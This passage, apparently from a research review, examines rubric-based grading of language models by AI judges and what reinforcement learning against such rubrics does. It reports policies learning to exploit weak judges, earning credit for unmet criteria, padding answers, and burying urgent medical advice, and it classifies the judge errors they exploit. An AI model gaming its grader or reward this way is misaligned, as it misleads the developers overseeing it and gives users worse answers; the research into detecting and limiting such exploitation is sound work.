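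The grading format explains much of this result. The judge answered yes or no to each criterion, and those answers determined the verdict, so the judge could not fail the report for the old keys even if it detected them. In a separate test on planted flaws, Sonnet caught 52% of the flawed reports with two of the hand-written criteria, 74% with four and all of them with six. It passed 95.8% of the correct reports in all three cases.

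However, judges sometimes impose requirements that the rubric doesn't contain, and *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described a filter for copied code because the answer didn't explicitly say the filter was necessary. Another judge ignored a criterion about language and gave credit for English because the user had written in English. These additions were errors, so they give little reassurance that a judge will notice when a rubric omits something important.

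### What the open criterion requires of the judge

The rubric with the open criterion began as a draft by Claude Opus 5.5. Opus revised it after seeing 36 reports from four of the environments, each with a label saying whether it should pass. The revised rubric asked, in effect, whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. (When models later revised this rubric without labels, they often deleted or narrowed that criterion.)

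The labelled reports included the unforeseen omissions from those four environments, so only the other eight omissions are a fair test. With Sonnet as judge, the new rubric caught all eight, but it passed only 75% of the correct reports from those environments, compared with 95.8% for the hand-written rubric. Asgari and colleagues trace all the wrongly failed reports to criteria left over from Opus's first draft, not to the open criterion.

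The remedy depended on what the judge could see. In the storage environment, the judge had to compare a three-sentence report with a seven-line inventory and notice that the report left out one line. Few real tasks come with a complete list of what a good answer should contain, and when one does, the rubric writer could use the list too.

Suppose the rubric for the sore-throat reply included the criterion "Does not omit any other important safety advice". A judge that knew about carbimazole would fail the reply, but one that didn't would probably pass it, for the same reason that the writer left the warning off the list. An open criterion relies on the judge's ability instead of the writer's foresight. It is useful when the judge knows more than the writer or has documents that the writer lacked, but it gives up the narrow questions that were meant to help weak judges.

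### Grading without a list

Supporters can reply that judges without a rubric overlook omissions too. Asgari and colleagues gave the judges the inventory, which contained the information needed to notice what was missing, and asked only whether each report was correct. Sonnet passed every report that had missed a planted problem, Haiku passed 83% of them, and Opus passed 75%. With the six hand-written criteria, Sonnet had caught them all.

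The comparison is somewhat unfair to rubric-free grading because its instructions didn't mention completeness. In another condition, Sonnet rated groundedness, completeness and usefulness from 1 to 5, without specific criteria. When only top marks counted as a pass, it failed every report with a missed problem but also failed 44% of the correct ones. When 4 was enough, it passed 58% of the reports with a missed problem. A general reminder to check for completeness helped, but much less than naming the problems did.

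Supporters can also point out that some requirements don't change as models improve. A medical answer should be true and safe whoever writes it, and a spreadsheet should stay within the limits the user set. Chen and colleagues describe a class of criteria based on lasting principles and professional standards. The writer of such a criterion has to foresee the kind of fault, but not every instance of it. In the storage environment, one hand-written criterion required that the report not claim any exposure that wasn't there. With it, the judge caught an invented public folder on the backup account, which the criterion didn't mention.

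This is a good reply for false statements, because they appear in the answer and the judge can check them. It is weaker for omissions, because the judge has to think of what is missing. Even for false statements, the judge needs a way to find out what is true. The inventory provided that in this experiment, but a strong model's answer may contain claims that the judge can't check at all.

General principles also do little to reward unforeseen merits. For tasks with many valid answers, Chen and colleagues describe a method that counts an answer's errors instead of checking for expected features, since errors may be easier to list than all the ways to be right. This method doesn't penalize an answer for being unusual, but it gives no extra credit when the unusual answer is better.

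### Correct answers that fail the rubric

A rubric writer can also demand too much. Asgari and colleagues asked Opus to write 12 criteria for each environment from the inventory alone. Using these criteria, Sonnet passed only 4% of the correct reports, and the other judges did no better. For the storage environment, Opus required the report to recommend closing the public folder and to mention that the accounts lacked protection against accidental deletion, though the task required neither. Correct reports failed because they didn't match Opus's own idea of a good report.

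Smaller mistakes can also add up when an answer must meet every criterion. If the judge's wrong rejections are independent, the probability that a correct answer passes is the product of its chances on the individual criteria. With ten criteria that each wrongly fail 5% of correct answers, it is

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

so about 40% of correct answers fail, although none of the criteria looks especially bad on its own.

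A weighted sum penalizes each failed criterion less. With the same ten criteria at equal weights, a correct answer would score 0.95 on average. Allowing one failed criterion raised the share of correct reports that passed Opus's first draft from 5.6% to 69.4%. But leniency also reduces the penalty for serious faults, as with the dangerous dose in the sore-throat example.

Asgari and colleagues found a similar problem in RAGTruth, a collection of real model outputs, labelled by people, that are supposed to answer questions about or summarize a source text faithfully. Without a rubric, Sonnet passed 81% of the faithful responses and caught 88% of the unfaithful ones. With ten general criteria written by Opus, it caught 95% of the unfaithful responses but passed only 41% of the faithful ones.

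One response explained that Oracle had two chief executives because its founder had stepped down from the job. The human annotators accepted this, but the judge failed it under a criterion against conclusions that go beyond the source. Older models had written the responses, so the judge was probably stronger than they were. The error came from a rule that was too strict for a task that requires some inference.

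Developers can easily overlook this kind of error if they test a rubric mostly on bad answers. Opus's first draft for the cloud environments caught 98.6% of the flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of the correct ones. On a test set in which 90% of the reports are flawed, that rubric would still be 89% accurate.

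## Whether weak judges can decide the individual criteria

Even a complete rubric is useful only if the judge applies its criteria correctly. Supporters of rubrics expect this to be easy. In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue that each yes-or-no check is simple enough for a language model to answer consistently. Researchers have tested judges on ordinary answers and on answers from models trained on the judge's verdicts. The second kind is much harder to judge.

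### Errors on ordinary answers

Mahmoud and colleagues ran both tests. In the first test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions before any training. Several candidate judges marked the answers against the RubricHub rubrics, and the researchers compared each verdict with the majority vote of their panel of three frontier models.

| Judge | Agreement: medicine | Agreement: science | False passes: medicine | False passes: science | False fails: medicine | False fails: science |
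|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |

The false passes and false fails are shares of all verdicts (the three figures for each field add up to about 100%), which makes the judges look stricter than they were. The untrained policy earned about 30% of the available reward in science, which suggests that roughly 70% of the verdicts should have been fails. If so, GPT-4o-mini passed about 28% of the criteria it should have failed.

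A model's size is a poor guide to how well it judges. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on about 90% of verdicts, while Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on less than 70%. This fits *QUBRIC*'s argument that reliability in applying a rubric matters more than general capability. Goel and colleagues also used Qwen3-30B-A3B to judge research plans. They had it list each plan's weaknesses first, which may have made it less lenient.

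The panel can be wrong too, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel members scored 79–81 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, while GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. On this measure, the weak judge was only three to seven points behind the panel. The answers came from GPT-4 models not trained against these judges, so the check doesn't show how well the panel grades answers from a model that has learned to score well with its judge.

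The judges in these experiments received the whole rubric in one call and returned a verdict on every criterion. When Mahmoud and colleagues instead gave them one medical criterion per call, the judges' agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

### What training does to the errors

Mahmoud and colleagues then trained the policy four times, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one in each field. There were 12,519 training questions in medicine and 19,806 in science. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the previous check, and calculated what share of them the panel rejected. They call this the exploitation rate:

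$$E=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}$$

Here $w_{i,k}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for question $i$. $N_{i,k}$ is 1 if the judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check, and $J_{i,k}$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Each is 0 otherwise.

Suppose the judge at first credits a sore-throat reply only for the penicillin warning. At the next check, it also credits the emergency signs (weight 5), the examination or swab (4) and the question about the earlier reaction (3), adding 12 points. All three panel members reject the examination criterion, because the reply only mentions that doctors sometimes take swabs. Two of them also reject the question about the reaction. Only unanimous rejections count, so the exploitation rate is 4/12, or 33%. If a majority were enough, it would be 7/12, or 58%. Because they require unanimity,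 Mahmoud and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds.

| Training judge | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new credit was for criteria that the whole panel thought the answers hadn't met. This share may have risen partly because real improvements became rarer. A steady number of wrong credits would then make up more of the new credit, even if the policy weren't getting better at misleading the judge.

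But the policy's answers eventually got worse. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.246 to 0.379 at step 250 and fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave it kept rising. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as judge, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 on HealthBench and had barely fallen by step 450.

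Training with the weak judge therefore improved the policy, and most of the gain remained even after training had gone on too long. But as with Goel and colleagues' research plans, the judge's scores did not show when to stop.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with 14B and 32B versions of the policy. The exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger policies didn't exploit the judge noticeably more, but even the 32B model was far weaker than frontier models and not clearly stronger than GPT-4o-mini.

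### Three ways to credit a claim that isn't there

The four runs produced 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three main types. The examples below apply these types to the sore-throat rubric.

| Failure | Share | What the judge accepts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compound | 36.0% | Part of a criterion that has several requirements | The reply says not to take amoxicillin but doesn't explain that it is a penicillin |
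| Implicit as explicit | 34.6% | Something the answer suggests but doesn't say | The reply calls trouble breathing serious but doesn't tell the user to seek emergency care |
| Imprecise verification | 29.4% | A related claim in place of the required one | The reply recommends a check-up after the antibiotics, when the criterion requires an examination before them |

The judges had instructions to pass a criterion only if every part of it held, so the partial-compound errors weren't due to vague instructions. Splitting compound criteria into single claims should prevent many of these errors, but it wouldn't help with the other two types, which can occur even when a criterion makes only one claim.

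GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but each type of error made up nearly the same share of the total for both judges, and these shares barely changed during training. The policy seems to have found more cases of the same few weaknesses rather than new ones. This is somewhat reassuring because developers can look for these errors before training, though a more capable policy might find other weaknesses.

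### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to tell when to stop training without a panel of stronger models, which they call the self-internalization gap. They show the policy the rubric and have it write 10 answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

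$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\bigl(\ell_{\text{without}}-\ell_{\text{with}}\bigr)$$

Each $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of one answer. The gap is normally negative, because the policy assigns these answers a higher probability when it is given the rubric that prompted them. If the gap moves towards zero, the policy has begun to answer as if it had been given the rubric.

In all four runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's score (correlation 0.91–0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. When the training judge was weak, its score peaked only at or near the end of the run, so a developer relying on that score would have trained for too long.

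The panel gave the untrained policy 0.75 when the policy could see the medical rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. The policy could already write most of what the criteria required, and training had to teach it to do so without seeing them. The signal depends on how well the policy understands the rubric, so it might work even better for a policy that understands the criteria better than its judge does. The experiments didn't test this. The signal also tracks only what the rubric covers, so it would miss the decline that frontier judges found when they compared the answers without a rubric.

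### Judges that almost always agreed

Asgari and colleagues found much smaller differences between judges. They had Haiku and Opus grade their cloud-security reports with six versions of the rubrics that Sonnet had already applied. The judges agreed on 97.0–98.1% of 4,806 decisions about individual criteria. When the same judge applied the same rubric twice, up to 3.2% of its answers changed, so replacing the judge made about as much difference as running it again.

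The judges differed far more without specific criteria. All three passed nearly all of the correct reports when they used the hand-written criteria. When they gave general ratings from 1 to 5 instead, and only a 5 counted as a pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. This is some of the best evidence that explicit criteria can make the choice of judge less important.

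GPT-4o-mini may have done so badly on medical and science criteria because they can require knowledge that the judge isn't given. Asgari and colleagues gave their judge the inventory, so it only had to compare two short texts to decide whether a report correctly named the exposed folder. A medical criterion may require the judge to know, for example, whether two drug names refer to the same thing.

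That can't be the main reason. The three members of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel came from different companies and had no inventory, but each agreed with the other two on 95–97% of medical and science verdicts. If these criteria were hard to decide without a source text, the panel should have disagreed more often, unless its members all knew the relevant facts. Most criteria also state the fact the judge should look for. In a sample of the rubrics, criteria that required the judge to check for itself whether something was true carried only 3.6% of the weight.

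The failure types also suggest that judges' errors come more from poor reading than from missing knowledge. A judge doesn't need to know medicine to notice that an answer gives one reason when the criterion requires two. Knowledge is more likely to matter for imprecise verification, when the judge has to decide whether a related claim means the same thing as the one in the criterion.

Two other differences probably explain more. Haiku 5.5, the weakest judge in one study, is a much newer model than GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge in the other, and may be better at this task. The security reports were only a few sentences long, while the medical and science answers could run to 2,000 tokens, which gave the judge many more chances to find something that looked like the required claim. The Claude models' high agreement might also reflect shared habits, but they caught all the planted flaws with the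 hand-written rubric, so they weren't just making the same mistakes. To separate these explanations, someone would have to hide the inventory from the same judges or give the medical judges a source text to check against.

### Damaged answers and reversed criteria

Another way to test a judge is to change an answer so that its score should fall. Sharma, Kenstler and Liu did this in *RubricRobustness* (2026) with HealthBench and WildBench, a benchmark of more general questions. They reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted parts of the answers or added irrelevant text.

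Reversed statements lowered the scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant text had much less effect, and scores often didn't fall by 25% until it affected more than 35% of an answer's sentences.

The first result helps the supporters' case, because it shows that graders notice when an answer contradicts the criteria. The second may reflect a flaw in the rubric rather than a judging error, since a judge that ignores the padding is applying the rubric correctly if no criterion mentions relevance. The changes in *RubricRobustness* are also much cruder than what a policy learns. A trained policy rarely produces the opposite of what a criterion asks for, and instead produces something close enough that the judge gives it credit.

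*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) is less encouraging. It used answers from Gemma and LLaMA models to 1,000 HealthBench conversations. Mistral-7B rewrote one criterion for each answer to mean the opposite, leaving the answer unchanged, and the researchers checked the rewritten criteria by hand. If the judge was reading both the criterion and the answer, its verdict should usually have reversed, but it did so for only 16.8% of the Gemma answers and 32.2% of the LLaMA answers.

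Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct, since a reply that doesn't mention a throat swab fails both "recommends a throat swab" and "advises against a throat swab". But such omissions are unlikely to explain all the unchanged verdicts. Asgari and colleagues note that the same study also found that the text of a criterion alone can predict the judge's verdict on HealthBench. A judge that passes any criterion that sounds like a typical good one could agree with experts quite often on ordinary answers, because those answers often meet typical criteria, and still be easy to exploit in training.

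This is compatible with the results for reversed answers. Reversing many statements changes the total even if a good share of the verdicts stay the same, so a lower total doesn't show that the individual verdicts are reliable.

### Leaving out criteria at random

If a weak judge makes the same mistakes at every step, a policy can learn to exploit them during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make the reward a less stable target. At every training step, they leave out a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria, but always keep at least three. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

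Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on RubricHub questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their stronger reference judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much. The largest Qwen3 model may have been close to GPT-4o-mini in ability, but Claude was clearly stronger than both. They tested the trained models on two other collections, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science.

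Without dropout, the 8B policy showed the pattern that Mahmoud and colleagues had found. On the medical test, its score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. The difference between the two judges' scores grew from 29 to 44 points. The table shows the average scores from Claude late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Policy | Medicine: none dropped | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science: none dropped | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
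|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped in most of these runs and never lowered the late average. This may be partly because many rubrics repeat general criteria such as "well-organized". A policy can satisfy such a criterion on every question by opening each answer with a bulleted summary, but with dropout this no longer earns reward at every step. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

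However, the judge still makes the same mistakes, and dropout only slows how quickly the policy exploits them. Without dropout, the 8B policy's science score fell 21.5 points from its peak. With half the criteria removed, it fell 16.4 points. The run without dropout had peaked at 67.5, so stopping it there would have worked much better than letting the dropout run continue. Dropout is most useful to a developer who can't tell when the peak has passed.

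Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried Block Dropout, which groups similar criteria and removes them together. It raised the reference judge's scores further at the same dropout rate.

### Judges that don't know the answer

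The training experiments mostly used judges at least as capable as the policy. Two other lines of work deal more directly with a judge that knows less. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) had people label whether language models' answers were correct, including answers to finance and accounting questions, and compared these labels with model judges' verdicts. Judges agreed with people much less on questions they couldn't answer correctly themselves, and high average agreement could hide this. Giving judges correct answers written by people helped so much that a weak judge with these references could agree with people more than a strong judge with model-written ones.

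A rubric can help in the same way, as it did in the sodium bicarbonate example, but only on the points it lists. An incorrect criterion would mislead the judge, just as a wrong reference answer would.

The second line of work is mathematical. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model answers correctly. Experts can check a few answers, and a judge can check all of them. Debiasing methods use the experts' labels to estimate the judge's errors and correct its average score. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model, no such method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

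An example shows why. Suppose the model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge would also get 90 right. In a very favourable case, the judge knows the answers to all 10 questions that the model got wrong, so it catches every error. But its own 10 mistakes must then fall on questions that the model got right, and it marks those answers wrong as well. Half of its 20 objections are false. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the number of expert labels needed falls to a fraction

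$$1-r^2$$

of the original number, where $r$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Here $r^2$ is about 0.44, so the developer still needs 56 expert labels for every 100 needed without the judge. Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in practice were smaller still.

The theorem concerns measuring a model's average performance, so it doesn't rule out training a policy to outperform its judge. Such training only requires that better answers score higher than worse ones often enough. An expert rubric can also make the judge more accurate than the model on the listed points, and then the limit no longer applies.

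But a rubric doesn't remove the difficulty for very strong models, because as a model fails fewer criteria, the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of the failures it records. Suppose a judge decides 95% of criteria correctly, whether the right verdict is a pass or a fail. If a model meets 70% of 1,000 criteria, the judge records 320 failures, of which 285 (89%) are real. If a stronger model meets 95% of them, the judge records 95 failures, of which only about half are real. To bring that share back to 89%, the judge would have to decide about 99.4% of criteria correctly.

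## What training on a rubric does to qualities it leaves out

Even if a judge decided every criterion correctly, training would reward only the qualities on the list, and the others could get better or worse. A policy that learns more medicine to meet its criteria will probably give better advice on other points too. But if a policy meets more criteria by packing its answers with facts, those answers may become harder to follow and contain more mistakes.

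Economists have studied this problem in employment contracts. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that when employees have several tasks, paying them for the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers by test results, for example, may get less teaching of whatever the test leaves out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies research on contracts to AI, and treats gaps in a reward as a fundamental problem rather than a result of poor engineering. It adds that people also take into account whether their community considers an action wrong, even when nobody pays them to. A model trained on a rubric gets no reward for avoiding such actions unless a criterion covers them.

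### Nine units of effort

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model an AI system that maximizes a score based on only some of the qualities a person cares about. More of any quality is always better, each has a lowest possible level, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a highest-scoring outcome, every quality left out of the score is at its lowest level. Otherwise, the system could raise its score by moving some resources from an omitted quality to a scored one.

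For example, suppose a policy divides nine units of effort among the completeness, safety and accuracy of an answer, and the rubric covers only completeness and safety. Each quality is worth the square root of the effort spent on it, so extra effort on one quality brings smaller and smaller gains. The rubric score $R$ and the true value $V$ are

$$R=\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b},\qquad V=\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}+\sqrt{c},\qquad a+b+c=9$$

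where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the effort spent on completeness, safety and accuracy.

| Completeness | Safety | Accuracy | Rubric score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.74 | 5.16 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

Moving all the effort to the listed qualities raises the rubric score by 22% and lowers the true value by 18%. Most of that loss comes from the last effort moved: taking the first unit from accuracy lowers the true value by 0.04, while taking the last lowers it by 0.76. A developer who trained only lightly on this rubric would lose very little true value.

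### When the argument fails

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the harm has no limit. Roughly, any change that goes far enough in one direction must become either impossible with the available resources or very bad, and at least one unlisted quality must be able to fall very low. The nine-unit example doesn't meet these conditions because its true value can't drop below zero. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth objects that the conditions exclude every case with a limit on how bad things can get. The harm from one medical answer may be serious but is finite, so this second theorem is probably of little use for rubrics.

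Neth proposes a more modest condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some unlisted quality start above its lowest level, and that every possible outcome with that quality at its lowest level be worse than the starting point. If both hold, maximizing the score eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. The example meets this condition because the true value started at 5.20 and can't exceed 4.24 without accuracy.

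Training on a rubric that omits a quality may still leave the user better off than before if the policy is small and initially uses its effort badly. Suppose an untrained policy wastes most of its nine units of effort and gets only one unit's worth of each quality, for a true value of 3. Training could first put the wasted effort into completeness and safety, raising each to 4 while accuracy, which the rubric omits, stays at 1. The true value would then be 5. Further training would take the last unit from accuracy and lower the true value to 4.24. The user would be worse off than at the peak but still better off than before training.

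The argument also fails if the qualities don't compete. Training on a criterion about penicillin allergy might teach a policy to check a patient's drugs more carefully, so that it flags the carbimazole as well. Qualities such as completeness and brevity are more likely to compete, because more of one usually means less of the other.

Even when the qualities do compete, the theorems cover only the end result of training, not how quickly the harm appears. Neth points out that true value can start to fall immediately. Developers therefore need experiments to find out whether ordinary amounts of training cause any harm.

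### The same judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such damage in the medical run with the strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B. They had a panel of three frontier models compare the untrained and fully trained policies' answers to 500 questions. The panel chose the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but chose the untrained policy's answer on 78.4% when it judged without them.

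Of the 432 questions where neither comparison ended in a tie, the panel preferred the trained policy when judging with the rubric but the untrained policy when judging without it on 304, or 70%. Errors by the training judge can't be the main reason, because the frontier models also preferred the trained policy when they applied the same rubrics.

The panel rated each answer without the rubrics, giving it a score from 1 to 7 on each of five qualities and an overall mark. The table shows how the average ratings changed with training. The second column shows the changes for the same trained policy on HealthBench questions.

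| Quality | Change on RubricHub questions | Change on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Completeness improved, but conciseness, relevance and factual correctness got worse, much as the theory predicts. A better training judge reduced the harm. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B.

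The HealthBench result is much milder. Judging without a rubric, the panel still preferred the untrained policy, but only on about 57% of the questions that didn't end in a tie. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the smaller effect to HealthBench's rubrics, which give more weight to faults. That can't explain the ratings in the table, because the policy hadn't trained on those rubrics and the panel didn't use them. A simpler explanation is that training made the policy's answers 1.7 times as long on HealthBench, compared with 2.8 times as long on the RubricHub questions.

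The panel's judgment without the rubrics isn't ground truth either. No physicians compared the answers, and the panel's instructions were quite close to a general rubric. The instructions listed conciseness as one of the five qualities, and the judges had to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. A policy that had learned to write long lists was therefore likely to do badly.

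The scale for factual correctness was also based on the number of errors rather than the proportion of claims that were false. An answer with one or two minor errors scored 5, and one with five or more scored 1. If 10% of a policy's claims are false, a 20-claim answer contains two errors and scores 5, while a 60-claim answer contains six and scores 1. Mahmoud and colleagues found that when the policy met more of the criteria that reward content, its answers contained more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of false claims didn't change (−0.01). So each claim may be no less reliable than before, but a patient who reads the longer answer still sees more false ones.

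### Criteria for what an answer contains

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from the kind of criteria people and models tend to write. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalize faults, such as false statements or invented eligibility rules, carried 8.6%. The remaining 1.1% fitted neither group. The sore-throat rubric is a little more balanced, since 5 of its 25 points go to its one criterion about a fault.

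This imbalance makes sense because a physician can list the facts a good answer should include, but nobody can list every way an answer might ramble or mislead.

During training, the share of content criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor. A policy can add the same disclaimer to almost every answer, so this gain needn't reflect a better understanding of when a patient is in danger. The gain was only 12.5 points on criteria that required a specific medical statement, though these carried about half the weight.

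Answers that met more content criteria tended to be longer than other answers to the same question, with a correlation of 0.53. Fault criteria showed no such relationship. These results fit the explanation, but they are correlations, and each run used only one random seed. A direct test would require changing the balance of the rubrics and training again.

Automated tests, which developers often use to grade code, are a partial parallel to rubrics. METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, reported in 2025 that an agent's code often passed a project's tests but still needed better documentation, test coverage or code quality before the project could have accepted it. The tests left out qualities that the maintainers cared about. But METR didn't train the agent on the tests, so its result isn't evidence that training widens this gap.

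### Easy criteria that make up for a critical one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum, because it lets a policy make up for missing the most important decision in a case with points from lesser items. A reminder to drink fluids may earn as many points as correctly sending a patient to hospital, and the reminder is much easier to learn.

The study trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions, with Doubao-mini as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is surely more capable than the trained model, then graded the results. It measured coverage with the criteria that HealthBench's physicians had written for each conversation, and appropriateness with HealthBench's consensus criteria, which physicians agreed on for common situations. The consensus criteria cover, for example, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly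 or buries it in other text.

Ordinary rubric training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained policy's answers were about four times as long. It answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case. In another answer, the advice to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters.

The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and checked how the training reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

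The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria for each question into two to five groups. In an emergency case, the groups might cover ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets all the group's criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, which describes a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that loses the answer all the group's points.

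Grouping changes which improvements bring the most reward. Suppose a group carries a share $W$ of the total weight and the policy meets criterion $j$ with probability $p_j$, independently of the others. The expected reward $\mathbb{E}[R]$ then rises with $p_i$, the probability of meeting criterion $i$, at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=W\prod_{j\neq i}p_j$$

Suppose a group has three criteria of equal weight. The policy gives each of two easy pieces of advice 90% of the time but makes the critical referral only 20% of the time. Under an ordinary sum, raising any of the three probabilities by 10 percentage points adds 0.033$W$ to the expected reward. With grouping, the same improvement adds 0.081$W$ for the referral and 0.018$W$ for either easy piece of advice.

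The study compared several ways of turning the same medical rubrics into a reward. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria given triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
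| One overall rating, with the rubric in view | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

All the rows except ProRubric's used the same wording for the criteria, so this is good evidence that adding up separate verdicts itself does harm. The strict requirement to meet every criterion in a group seems less important, because a single overall rating and a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit both worked just as well. This agrees with the earlier finding by Gunjal and colleagues that one rating based on the whole rubric did better than adding up separate verdicts.

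However, ProRubric recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that ordinary training had lost. Its reward still adds up the groups, so a policy can gain by adding material. The policy trained with ProRubric wrote answers of about 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained policy. The untrained policy scored higher on appropriateness partly because of caution, since its answers also covered less. Even so, a developer who cared mainly about appropriateness would have done better not to train on these rubrics.

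The study's explanation is compatible with that of Mahmoud and colleagues, though the study presents it as an alternative. Adding up the scores for each criterion lets easy criteria make up for a missed critical one, and when too few criteria cover faults, a response can include extra material without losing points. The failure clauses address the second problem because they cover faults that the original criteria don't mention. Removing these clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, though that is within the variation between runs.

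Stopping early would not have helped much. In a separate set of runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps of ordinary training and ended at 23.8. The nine-unit example, where most of the harm comes late, understates the early harm here. Adding a penalty for moving away from the untrained model restored appropriateness only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the policy from learning.

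### Training that helped

The same method gave very different results outside medicine. The table shows how ordinary rubric training changed appropriateness in four fields, and how often two judges preferred the untrained model when they compared answers without a rubric. The preference figures leave out ties and inconsistent choices.

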